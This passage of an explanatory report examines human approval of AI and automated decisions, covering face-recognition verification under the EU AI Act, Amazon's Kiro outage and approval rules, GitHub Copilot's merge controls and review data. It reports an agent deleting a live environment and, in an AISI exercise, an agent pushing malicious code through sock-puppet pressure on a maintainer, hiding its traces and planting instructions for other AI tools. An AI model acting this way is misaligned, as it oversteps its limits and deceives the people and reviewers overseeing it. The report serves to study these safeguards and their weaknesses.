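| Qualification | Licensed clinician, competent in the issues involved | "Necessary competence, training and authority" |
| Number | One | At least two |
| Separateness | The clinician decides, not the software, but may work for the insurer and see the software's answer first | Each person verifies separately, but may see the system's answer first |
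| Information to consider | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances | Not specified |
| Time | Deadlines, but no minimum | Not specified |
| Workload | No limit | No limit |

The missing limits on workload matter because approval fatigue is a familiar problem, for example among software developers who approve a coding agent's requests. Even a rested approver with plenty of time may not be independent, because the machine has already given an answer. Article 14 addresses this risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes a requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

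### What people see after the machine has answered

Awareness may not be enough to stop people from following an algorithm. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people compared faces while the screen showed an invented algorithm's verdict. They followed the verdict even though the researchers had told them to ignore it.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured the effect with 376 volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer looked at 12 pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told one group that a computer had made this decision and the other that a human had. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people"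 for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

Volunteers shown the faces of two different people wrongly called them the same person 25% of the time if the pair was labeled "same", 17% if it was labeled "different", and 19% if it had no label. They were about as good at telling faces apart with a label as without one, but the label changed how much resemblance they needed before calling a pair a match. Paying more attention to the faces is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

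A label from a human swayed people as much as a label from a computer. Under the EU's rule, a second verifier who can see that the first has confirmed a match is therefore influenced by both the colleague and the machine.

The effect in this experiment was fairly small, and the 25% and 19% figures have overlapping margins of error. The volunteers were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. The 19% figure may be more worrying, because it means people missed about one false match in five even when nothing had influenced them. The researchers deliberately picked difficult pairs, but a system that searches a large database also tends to return people who look alike.

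A newer experiment tested a possible remedy, making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave their own answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

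Seeing the system's verdict raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But on the six pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% of its initial level when participants had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five. In 138 of the 774 decisions on these pairs, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. They did this after 33% of the answers they had called a guess, but only 6.7% of those they had called definite. Answering first gives little protection if people can change their answers afterwards, though these participants could not look at the faces again, which a real verifier normally can.

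A verifier who had agreed with every one of the machine's verdicts would have scored 92.3%, well above the participants' average, but missed all six errors. Regulators should therefore judge verifiers by how often they catch the machine's mistakes rather than by their overall accuracy.

### How much a second verifier adds

The match goes ahead only if two verifiers both confirm it. Howard's figures give a rough idea of what the two could achieve if their errors were independent.

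| What the verifiers see | False matches confirmed: one verifier | Two verifiers | Genuine matches confirmed: one verifier | Two verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and the label "same person" | 25% | 6% | 72% | 52% |
| Faces only | 19% | 4% | 70% | 49% |

Adding a second verifier removes most of the remaining false matches, a much larger gain than hiding the label gives. But two verifiers no better than these volunteers would also reject about half of the genuine matches, a false denial rate that few organisations would tolerate for long. Organisations would probably press their verifiers to confirm more matches. Trained examiners do better than the public, so the Act's requirement that verifiers be competent matters as much as its requirement that there be two of them.

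Real pairs of verifiers are unlikely to reach the 6%. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which two people who judged faces together did worse than independent errors would predict. If a system has picked a stranger who closely resembles the person on the watchlist, both verifiers see the same misleading resemblance. Poor images probably increase the errors. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered the faces, and blurred camera footage may have a similar effect.

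The word "separately" in Article 14(5) could impose a strict requirement or a weak one, depending on how regulators read it. Under the weakest reading, two people could each click "confirm" on the same screen, one after the other. Under a stronger one, the second verifier would not see the first's answer. Under either reading, both verifiers would know the machine's answer, because they receive a pair of faces only when the system has reported a match. An organisation could address this by mixing in pairs that the system had rejected, and by recording each person's first judgement so that nobody can revise it. Howard et al. and Hua et al. both cite research in which combining independent human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone.

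How regulators check compliance will also matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that two trained people signed off on a match, but, as with Citigroup's hard blocks, only a test with cases they should refuse can show whether they would stop a false one. California's regulators could test health insurers the same way, by slipping claims wrongly flagged by the software into a medical director's batch.

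## Amazon: an agent with an engineer's permissions, and the approval rules that followed

Amazon, like Citigroup, is largely free to decide who must approve changes to its own systems. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power, drew public attention to how Amazon made those decisions. An engineer there was using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. Kiro can change live systems as well as write code.

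### Two accounts of one outage

The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and GeekWire summarised its account. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on). The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

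In a rebuttal published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage was limited to one of the company's 39 regions, in mainland China according to GeekWire, and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. In the post, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted, and did not dispute the deletion.

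The two accounts also differ about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had played a part in two recent disruptions, and Techzine reported that the second involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying that the outage was in AWS, not that it happened.

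The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts are largely compatible on how the December outage happened. Neither is ideal evidence, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon has a product to protect.

### One role for every step

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. The engineer, however, "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Kiro was working under the engineer's role, so it could delete whatever the engineer could.

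According to the Financial Times, Kiro proposed the deletion and carried it out without review. Amazon's account leaves open the possibility that Kiro asked for approval and the engineer gave it. Even then, the proposal, approval and execution would all have taken place under one engineer's role, and no rule required a second person. The only remaining safeguard was the role's permissions, which allowed the deletion.

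Kiro's request for authorisation is more like one of Citigroup's soft warnings than a separate approval, because the engineer who answers the request can also configure it.

Amazon's spokesperson called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". This is half right. A narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether Kiro, a faulty script or a tired engineer attempted it, but an engineer asked to fix a live service would rarely start by deleting it. Four months after the rebuttal, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described agents' tendency to do this. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his example of an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it, with no attacker involved. An overly broad role may do no harm for years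 while only people use it, then cause an outage soon after an agent gets it.

### Peer review for production access

After the outage, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This requires a second person, who was missing before, to review access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

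Amazon's choice of the word "access" rather than "changes" also matters. A colleague reviewing a change sees what is about to happen to the system, but one reviewing an access request may decide only whether an engineer can enter it. If an engineer asked for access to fix a fault in Cost Explorer, a peer would have good reason to agree and would learn about the deletion only after it happened. If the rule works this way, it would probably not have prevented the December outage unless the peer had also noticed that the role was too broad.

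### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting to examine the causes.

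The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes his briefing note, which listed among the causes "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting and reported that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one.

The newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, also reported that under a new rule in the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Amazon's engineers already reviewed each other's code, as The Decoder points out, but a separate approval for AI-assisted work would be new.

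On 11 March Amazon denied that it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Business Insider, also citing internal documents, reported another rule. According to NDTV, Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on these systems had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

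| Rule | Where it comes from | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access at AWS | Amazon's post of 20 February | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Financial Times, from Treadwell's briefing note | Denied |
| Two reviews for changes to 335 retail systems, for 90 days | Business Insider, from internal documents | Not addressed in the post of 11 March |

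Amazon's denial is compatible with the two-review rule, because that rule applies to every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with the sentence in Treadwell's note. He may have been describing a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice that some teams already followed. Later commentary, including Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, often treats the sign-off rule as settled fact, but so far it is only a report that Amazon disputes.

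The two-review rule is also better designed, because it applies to particular systems. Such a rule is much harder to avoid than one about AI-assisted changes, since the software that deploys a change needs its destination. A rule about AI-assisted changes depends on engineers to say when they have used AI. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change by hand, as may have happened in the wiki incident, might not think of the change as AI-assisted, and a reviewer could not tell by reading it. A policy engine has the same weakness when it relies on a field the proposer filled in.

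In the wiki incident, the AI tool only proposed a course of action, which the engineer accepted and carried out. But the engineer seems to have relied on the tool's reading of the wiki, so the approval added no independent information. A senior colleague who knew the page was out of date could have caught the error. Amazon admitted that its systems had allowed the mistake "to have broader impact than it should have". Tighter limits on how much a single change can affect would have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had missed the error.

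### Brandwine's argument against repeated approval

In June Brandwine argued in an interview with The Register that companies rely too much on human approval (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He said that people asked to approve an agent's actions again and again will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

Brandwine compared them to emergency department staff, who jump at every alarm on their first day. The patient is usually fine, and after enough false alarms the staff stop responding. He calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. He would still use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", but not at high speed.

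Brandwine gave no figures for how quickly approvers at Amazon become less attentive, though others have measured approval fatigue among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His account fits the way Citigroup's traders dismissed pop-ups.

Clubic objects that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, however fast they work. An agent that maintains a shopping website probably falls outside that category. For high-risk systems, a company could not remove people just because of approval fatigue, and would have to find a form of oversight that people can sustain.

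### A separate identity for each agent

Under Brandwine's alternative, every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so a log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". Eric is still responsible if his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to record what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

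Responsibility of this kind applies after an outage, and the agent does not worry about it as Eric does. A separate identity is more useful for letting Amazon give the agent fewer permissions than Eric has. When an agent borrows an engineer's role, as Kiro did, a rule that checks only the role must either let both delete an environment or stop both. With separate identities, Amazon can let the engineer keep that permission for emergencies without giving it to the agent.

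The Next Web describes three layers of limits on what an agent can do:

- Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions whatever the task. Clubic gives the example of deleting entire servers.
- Each agent has a maximum set of permissions.
- Within that maximum, Amazon generates a narrower policy for each task, based on the task and on what the user intends.

A fixed rule against deleting live environments would have stopped Kiro in December, even if the engineer had approved the deletion. The policies generated for each task are more ambitious and probably more fragile, because the permissions the agent needs must be inferred from a request. If "upgrade the database" is interpreted as including permission to delete it, the policy will allow the mistake it should prevent. The fixed rules therefore still matter when the generated ones are wrong. Amazon also sells a product that checks an agent's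 actions against written rules before the agent carries them out.

Brandwine's last recommendation is to tell an agent why an action is refused. If Amazon tells an agent only that it lacks permission to delete a database, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. It might try to empty every table, which a rule against deleting databases may not cover. Brandwine says Amazon got "dramatically better results" by explaining that the action would disrupt production and by including "don't cause a production impact" in the agent's instructions.

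He did not publish numbers, but the idea is plausible and takes little effort. An agent that knows why an action was refused can rule out others that would do the same damage. But the explanation helps only if the agent acts on it. An agent following an attacker's instructions may ignore it or use it to work out where the limits are, so the hard block has to stay in place.

### The case for senior reviewers, and who would do the work

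Brandwine's argument applies best to an agent that asks for permission every few seconds. A code change can wait an hour while a senior engineer reads it as a whole and considers which other systems depend on it. Senior engineers also know things that nobody has written into a rule. A policy engine can block the deletion of a database, but it can't account for a wiki page being out of date unless somebody has recorded that.

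*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. The report advises companies to begin with human approval for new agents, widen an agent's autonomy once it has proved reliable, and be ready to narrow it again. It compares this to "probation for a new hire." It also advises companies to set security limits outside the agent, because agents can misinterpret or work around rules embedded in them. Beginning with human approval is compatible with Brandwine's position if the probation ends before the approvers stop paying attention.

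The obvious objection to senior sign-off at Amazon was that the company had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) argues that the rule would add work for a much smaller workforce, and quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily workload "untenable". Engineers also told the Financial Times that the layoffs had left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. Roytburg notes that the October layoffs fell mostly on middle managers, so the total is a poor guide to how many senior engineers were left to review code.

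The growing number of changes may be a bigger problem than the layoffs. In *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer who writes the blog Strategize Your Career in a personal capacity imagines AI raising an engineer's output from one change a day to five. A hypothetical team has eight junior and mid-level engineers and two senior ones, and each review takes 15 minutes.

| Situation | Reviews per senior engineer per day | Time needed |
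|---|---|---|
| One change per engineer, two seniors | 4 | 1 hour |
| Five changes per engineer, two seniors | 20 | 5 hours |
| Five changes per engineer, one senior | 40 | 10 hours |

In the last row, the senior engineer can either skim the changes or let them queue. Skimming leads to the decline that Brandwine described. When changes queue, people find ways around the queue. The AWS report found organisations where a two-week experiment could wait a month for approval, and some teams had stopped asking for it.

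The Amazon engineer would automate most of the checks instead. The engineer's team used to rely on manual deployments, with long checklists and approvals from several leaders, which gave everyone "a false sense of security". Automated tests scale with the number of changes, but they catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. It therefore seems best to automate the routine checks and have senior engineers review only the changes that could take down something important. The reported reset is closer to this than requiring sign-off on every AI-assisted change, although 335 systems is still a lot.

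### Amazon's guidance in October and November

Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers that autumn. In a memo published on 27 October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) explains that Amazon wants to judge engineers by long-term outcomes for customers, the business and their teams. He calls several easier measures "deeply flawed", including the number of code changes and reviews, and warns that they can do harm if managers turn them into targets.

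The warning about reviews is well founded, since counting approvals rewards speed, as Cigna's scorecards did. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that some Amazon employees had already gamed another metric, using an internal agent that could deploy code, among other things, to inflate their recorded AI usage.

Terkowitz relies on engineers' "strong ownership" of their work to avoid such behaviour, but Amazon still measures AI adoption. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the memo also recommends looking at the tenth percentile of adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. Engineers who use AI less because its output takes too long to check might reasonably worry about appearing there, even though the memo invites them to report that AI does not help with their work.

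In a blog post on 23 November, AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote that an agent should "at most" inherit the permissions of the person operating it, and should often have far fewer (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*). The upper limit alone would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage, because Kiro was using the engineer's own role, which was too broad.

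A week later, in Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, senior AWS engineer Marc Brooker described the company's approach as keeping people "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", meaning that they define in advance what an agent can do and which data it can reach. People make fewer decisions this way and can give each one more thought. But a mistake in a rule affects every later request the rule covers, as the misconfigured role showed, so the rules need a second reviewer.

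Garman also urged developers to stress-test their controls. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should consider independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls. Otherwise, a customer who gets all three from AWS would depend on AWS both to build the controls and to confirm that they work.

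## Code changes on GitHub: an agent proposes, a person merges

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where companies and volunteers store and develop software, specifies in its documentation where its coding agent, Copilot, may write, who may approve its work and who may not. Amazon, by contrast, has not said who counts as a peer when a colleague reviews an engineer's access to live systems.

### From task to release

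A project on GitHub keeps its code in a repository, whose main branch is usually the version the team releases. To change the main branch, a developer copies it to a new branch, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change held for review. The pull request shows every line the developer added or deleted. Colleagues can comment, ask for changes or approve, and the main branch stays as it was until someone merges the pull request.

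Copilot goes through the same process. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier examples keeps its payment software on GitHub, and a developer named Priya wants Copilot to fix an error in how it rounds sales tax.

1. Priya assigns the task to Copilot. Only people with write access to the repository can do this, according to GitHub, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else.
2. Copilot works in a sandbox with limited internet access. It gets a new branch, whose name starts with "copilot/", and can write to no other. If Priya had called on it in an existing pull request, it could have written to that pull request's branch instead.
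3. Copilot opens a draft pull request and adds its changes. By default, it also scans its code for security flaws, exposed passwords and unsafe outside components, and gets a second opinion from Copilot's code reviewer.
4. Copilot requests a review. People can discuss the change without setting the agent off, because it responds only when someone with write access mentions it by name, as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains.
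5. Someone with write access allows the project's automated tests to run.
6. A colleague approves the change and a person merges it. In many projects the merge starts the release automatically, so it may be the last human decision before customers get the new code.

Copilot cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own pull requests as ready for review. This is static separation of duties, because the agent can never be the approver.

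The arrangement also avoids the mistake behind Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, where Kiro worked under an engineer's role. Copilot can write to far less of the repository than Priya can. Its commits (saved sets of changes) name Copilot as the author and Priya as co-author, and each links to a log of the session.

Before it passes a task to Copilot, GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that a web page would not display, which are the software equivalent of white text on an invoice. Visible instructions still reach the agent, so the person who assigns a task should read all of it first, especially if a stranger wrote the bug report.

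### Why the tests need approval

Approving a test run matters because the tests execute code that the agent has just written. The tests run in GitHub Actions workflows, automated jobs defined in the repository, which may have access to passwords and other credentials. A manipulated agent could change a workflow so that it leaks these credentials during the tests, before anyone has decided whether to merge the code.

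GitHub therefore holds the workflows until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells that person to inspect the proposed changes before approving, especially any in the folder of workflow files.

The drawback is that no one learns whether Copilot's work passes the tests until a person clicks to approve the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets repository administrators drop this approval and get results faster, "despite the risks". Dropping it seems reasonable for a repository whose workflows hold no valuable credentials. The manufacturer's workflows might hold the credentials for releasing its payment software, and its administrator should move them out of the agent's reach before changing the setting.

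### Who counts as the approver

If the repository requires approvals, Priya's approval of the tax fix does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve the fix before anyone can merge it.

The rule treats Priya as a proposer because she asked for the change. Otherwise a dishonest developer could have Copilot write the code she wanted and then approve it as if a colleague had written it, controlling the change from start to finish. GitHub applies the same rule when Copilot runs automatically, on a schedule or in response to an event. The pull request then belongs to whoever set up the automation, and that person cannot approve it.

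This protection works only if the repository requires approvals. If it requires none, Priya can read Copilot's work and merge it herself. She would still be a separate check on the agent's mistakes, but nobody would be checking her decision to merge.

As GitHub describes it, the rule also applies only to the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request. Suppose a colleague, Tom, reviews the tax fix, tells Copilot to rewrite half of it, and then approves the result. Nothing in that description excludes him, even though he proposed part of what he is approving. A careful team would ask a third person to review the change.

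### A rule set and what it stops

Administrators set conditions for merging in branch rules, which GitHub checks before it lets anyone merge. They can also add a code-owner file to the repository, which lists the people responsible for particular files or folders. A branch rule can then require an owner's approval for any change to those files.

The manufacturer's code-owner file might assign the payments folder to its finance systems team, and the workflow folder and the code-owner file itself to its security team. The rules for its main branch could be:

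- Every change must arrive through a pull request.
- At least one person with write access must approve it, and neither its author nor the person who asked Copilot for it counts.
- If the change touches files that have an owner, someone from the owning team must approve.
- The automated tests must pass.
- Any new commit cancels earlier approvals.
- Nobody may bypass these rules, including administrators.

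| Attempted change | Result |
|---|---|
| Copilot writes directly to the main branch | Blocked, because Copilot can write only to its own branch and the change has no pull request |
| Priya approves the tax fix she asked for and tries to merge it | Blocked until someone else approves |
| A web developer approves a change to the payments folder | Blocked until someone from finance systems approves |
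| Copilot edits a workflow so that it skips a failing test | Blocked until someone from security approves |
| Copilot adds a commit after a colleague has approved | Blocked until someone approves the new version |
| Finance systems approves a change with a subtle flaw that no test covers | Merged |

The branch rules are a simple policy engine, and the merge button is its enforcement point. The engine uses GitHub's own records of who asked for a change and which files it touches, so a misleading summary by Copilot doesn't affect the result. Copilot also can't change a pull request's code owners by editing the code-owner file in that pull request, because GitHub uses the version on the main branch.

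These rules can check whether the right person clicked "approve", but not whether that person read the code. The flaw in the last row gets through unless the reviewer finds it.

### Reviewers outside the team

Many companies have tried to make approval stricter by moving it outside the team that wrote the change, sometimes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes to live systems. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software, examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2019). Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in live systems.

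DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release less often and in bigger batches, which are riskier. Its survey data supported this. But the survey cannot rule out that some companies added approvals because their software was already failing. It also measured typical changes and failures, so it provides little evidence on whether an outside board deters fraud.

Boards may also refuse very little. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review that found boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate can be reasonable, because most proposed changes are probably fine, but a board that rejects nothing all year is harder to defend unless teams withdraw their bad proposals before the meeting.

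DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review during development instead, supported by automated tests, and says this satisfies the usual regulatory requirement for segregation of duties. It also says that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Amazon's reported senior sign-off might have this problem, depending on whether the senior engineer works on the same code. DORA also warns against giving every change the same scrutiny. This is a good argument for code-owner files, which reserve specialists' attention for the files where a mistake would do the most damage.

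All of this predates coding agents. In a later survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their delivery was less stable. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) attribute the instability to the larger volume of changes reaching teams that lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. They also report that 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code, although 90% used AI at work.

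DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI-assisted development describes testing and change approval as bottlenecks once developers write code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). Developers also need extra time to check what the AI has written. Peer review may be better than review by a distant board, but peers also have limited time.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

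*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to examine how reviewers coped at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

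The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. A study by He and colleagues attributes only part of this increase to AI. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by making pull requests smaller. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

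The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. If the starting shares held in early 2025, every 100 pull requests from that period correspond to roughly the following numbers in April 2026:

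| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on more code than before, but about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers probably did not read all the extra pull requests with the same care.

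Some evidence is more favourable to the reviewers. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The decline in human review seems to have affected all code, whether or not AI wrote it.

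Studies of open-source projects give a mixed picture. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review, and that 67.5% came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. These contributors got their changes through faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. Ideally, they would get more scrutiny, since newcomers know the code least.

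*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories of AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents at once. It was already only about 50% for this group before the study could detect any AI use, so agents probably don't fully explain the low rate.

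### What flat revert rates can show

Quality did not visibly collapse with less human review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged was "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

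If human reviewers had been stopping many changes that would break the product within days, and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have gone up. Reverts did not go up, and He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't claim that it held up in every respect.

A revert rate cannot measure how good the reviewers are, because it depends on three things at once:

reverts = bad changes proposed × miss rate × share of missed changes that someone notices and undoes

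Suppose two teams each propose 1,000 changes. On the first team, 40 changes are bad, reviewers miss half of them, and developers later notice and revert half of the missed ones, which makes 10 reverts. On the second team, only 20 changes are bad, but reviewers miss all of them and developers again revert half, which also makes 10 reverts. So if agents write better code over time, or the automated tests improve, reviewers can stop reading the changes without the revert rate changing.

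Some bad changes never lead to a revert. A developer may repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Code that is merely hard to maintain causes trouble years later, and a security hole may stay unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Someone who plants malicious code will try to avoid giving anyone a reason to revert it, so a flat revert rate is almost no evidence about deliberate attacks.

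### An agent that pressed a maintainer to approve

In July 2026 an AI agent made such an attempt on a real open-source project during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The exercise used simulated networks, but AISI had left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened.

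One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a public project on GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers and opened a pull request. It then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

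Copilot's special restrictions did not apply to this agent, which was not Copilot and had opened its own accounts, but GitHub's ordinary permissions did. Under those permissions, an outsider can propose a change but cannot merge it, and approvals from people without write access do not count towards a required number. The agent could therefore only argue for its code, however many identities it created. Although a branch rule can automatically disregard support from these false identities, a maintainer has to recognise that what look like several independent supporters are one party.

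AISI discovered the attempt on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no real-world harm as a result.

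The conditions were unusual, and AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The maintainer faced the same pull request and pressure whatever the agent believed.

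One refusal is encouraging, but it does not show how often maintainers would miss such an attempt, and another maintainer might have been busier or more trusting. AISI credits human review and ordinary caution with preventing the worst outcomes. It also concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI is adding tighter network controls to its own tests, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, so that an attempt like this one might never reach a maintainer.

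Open-source projects cannot impose such limits on other people's agents, but projects with more than one maintainer can require a second maintainer to approve changes to sensitive files. Using an AI model as the reviewer would not necessarily be safer, because the agents in AISI's tests also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

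## Cedar rules at Amazon's agent gateway: how approval rules are written as code

GitHub's branch rules cover only merging code, and administrators choose from conditions that GitHub supplies. A company whose agents pay refunds or change bookings has to write rules for its own tools. Amazon sells a policy engine for this, called Policy in AgentCore, as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. The engine became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed and, as InfoQ (2026) reports, contributed to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in late 2025.

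### One refund call, from the agent to the tool

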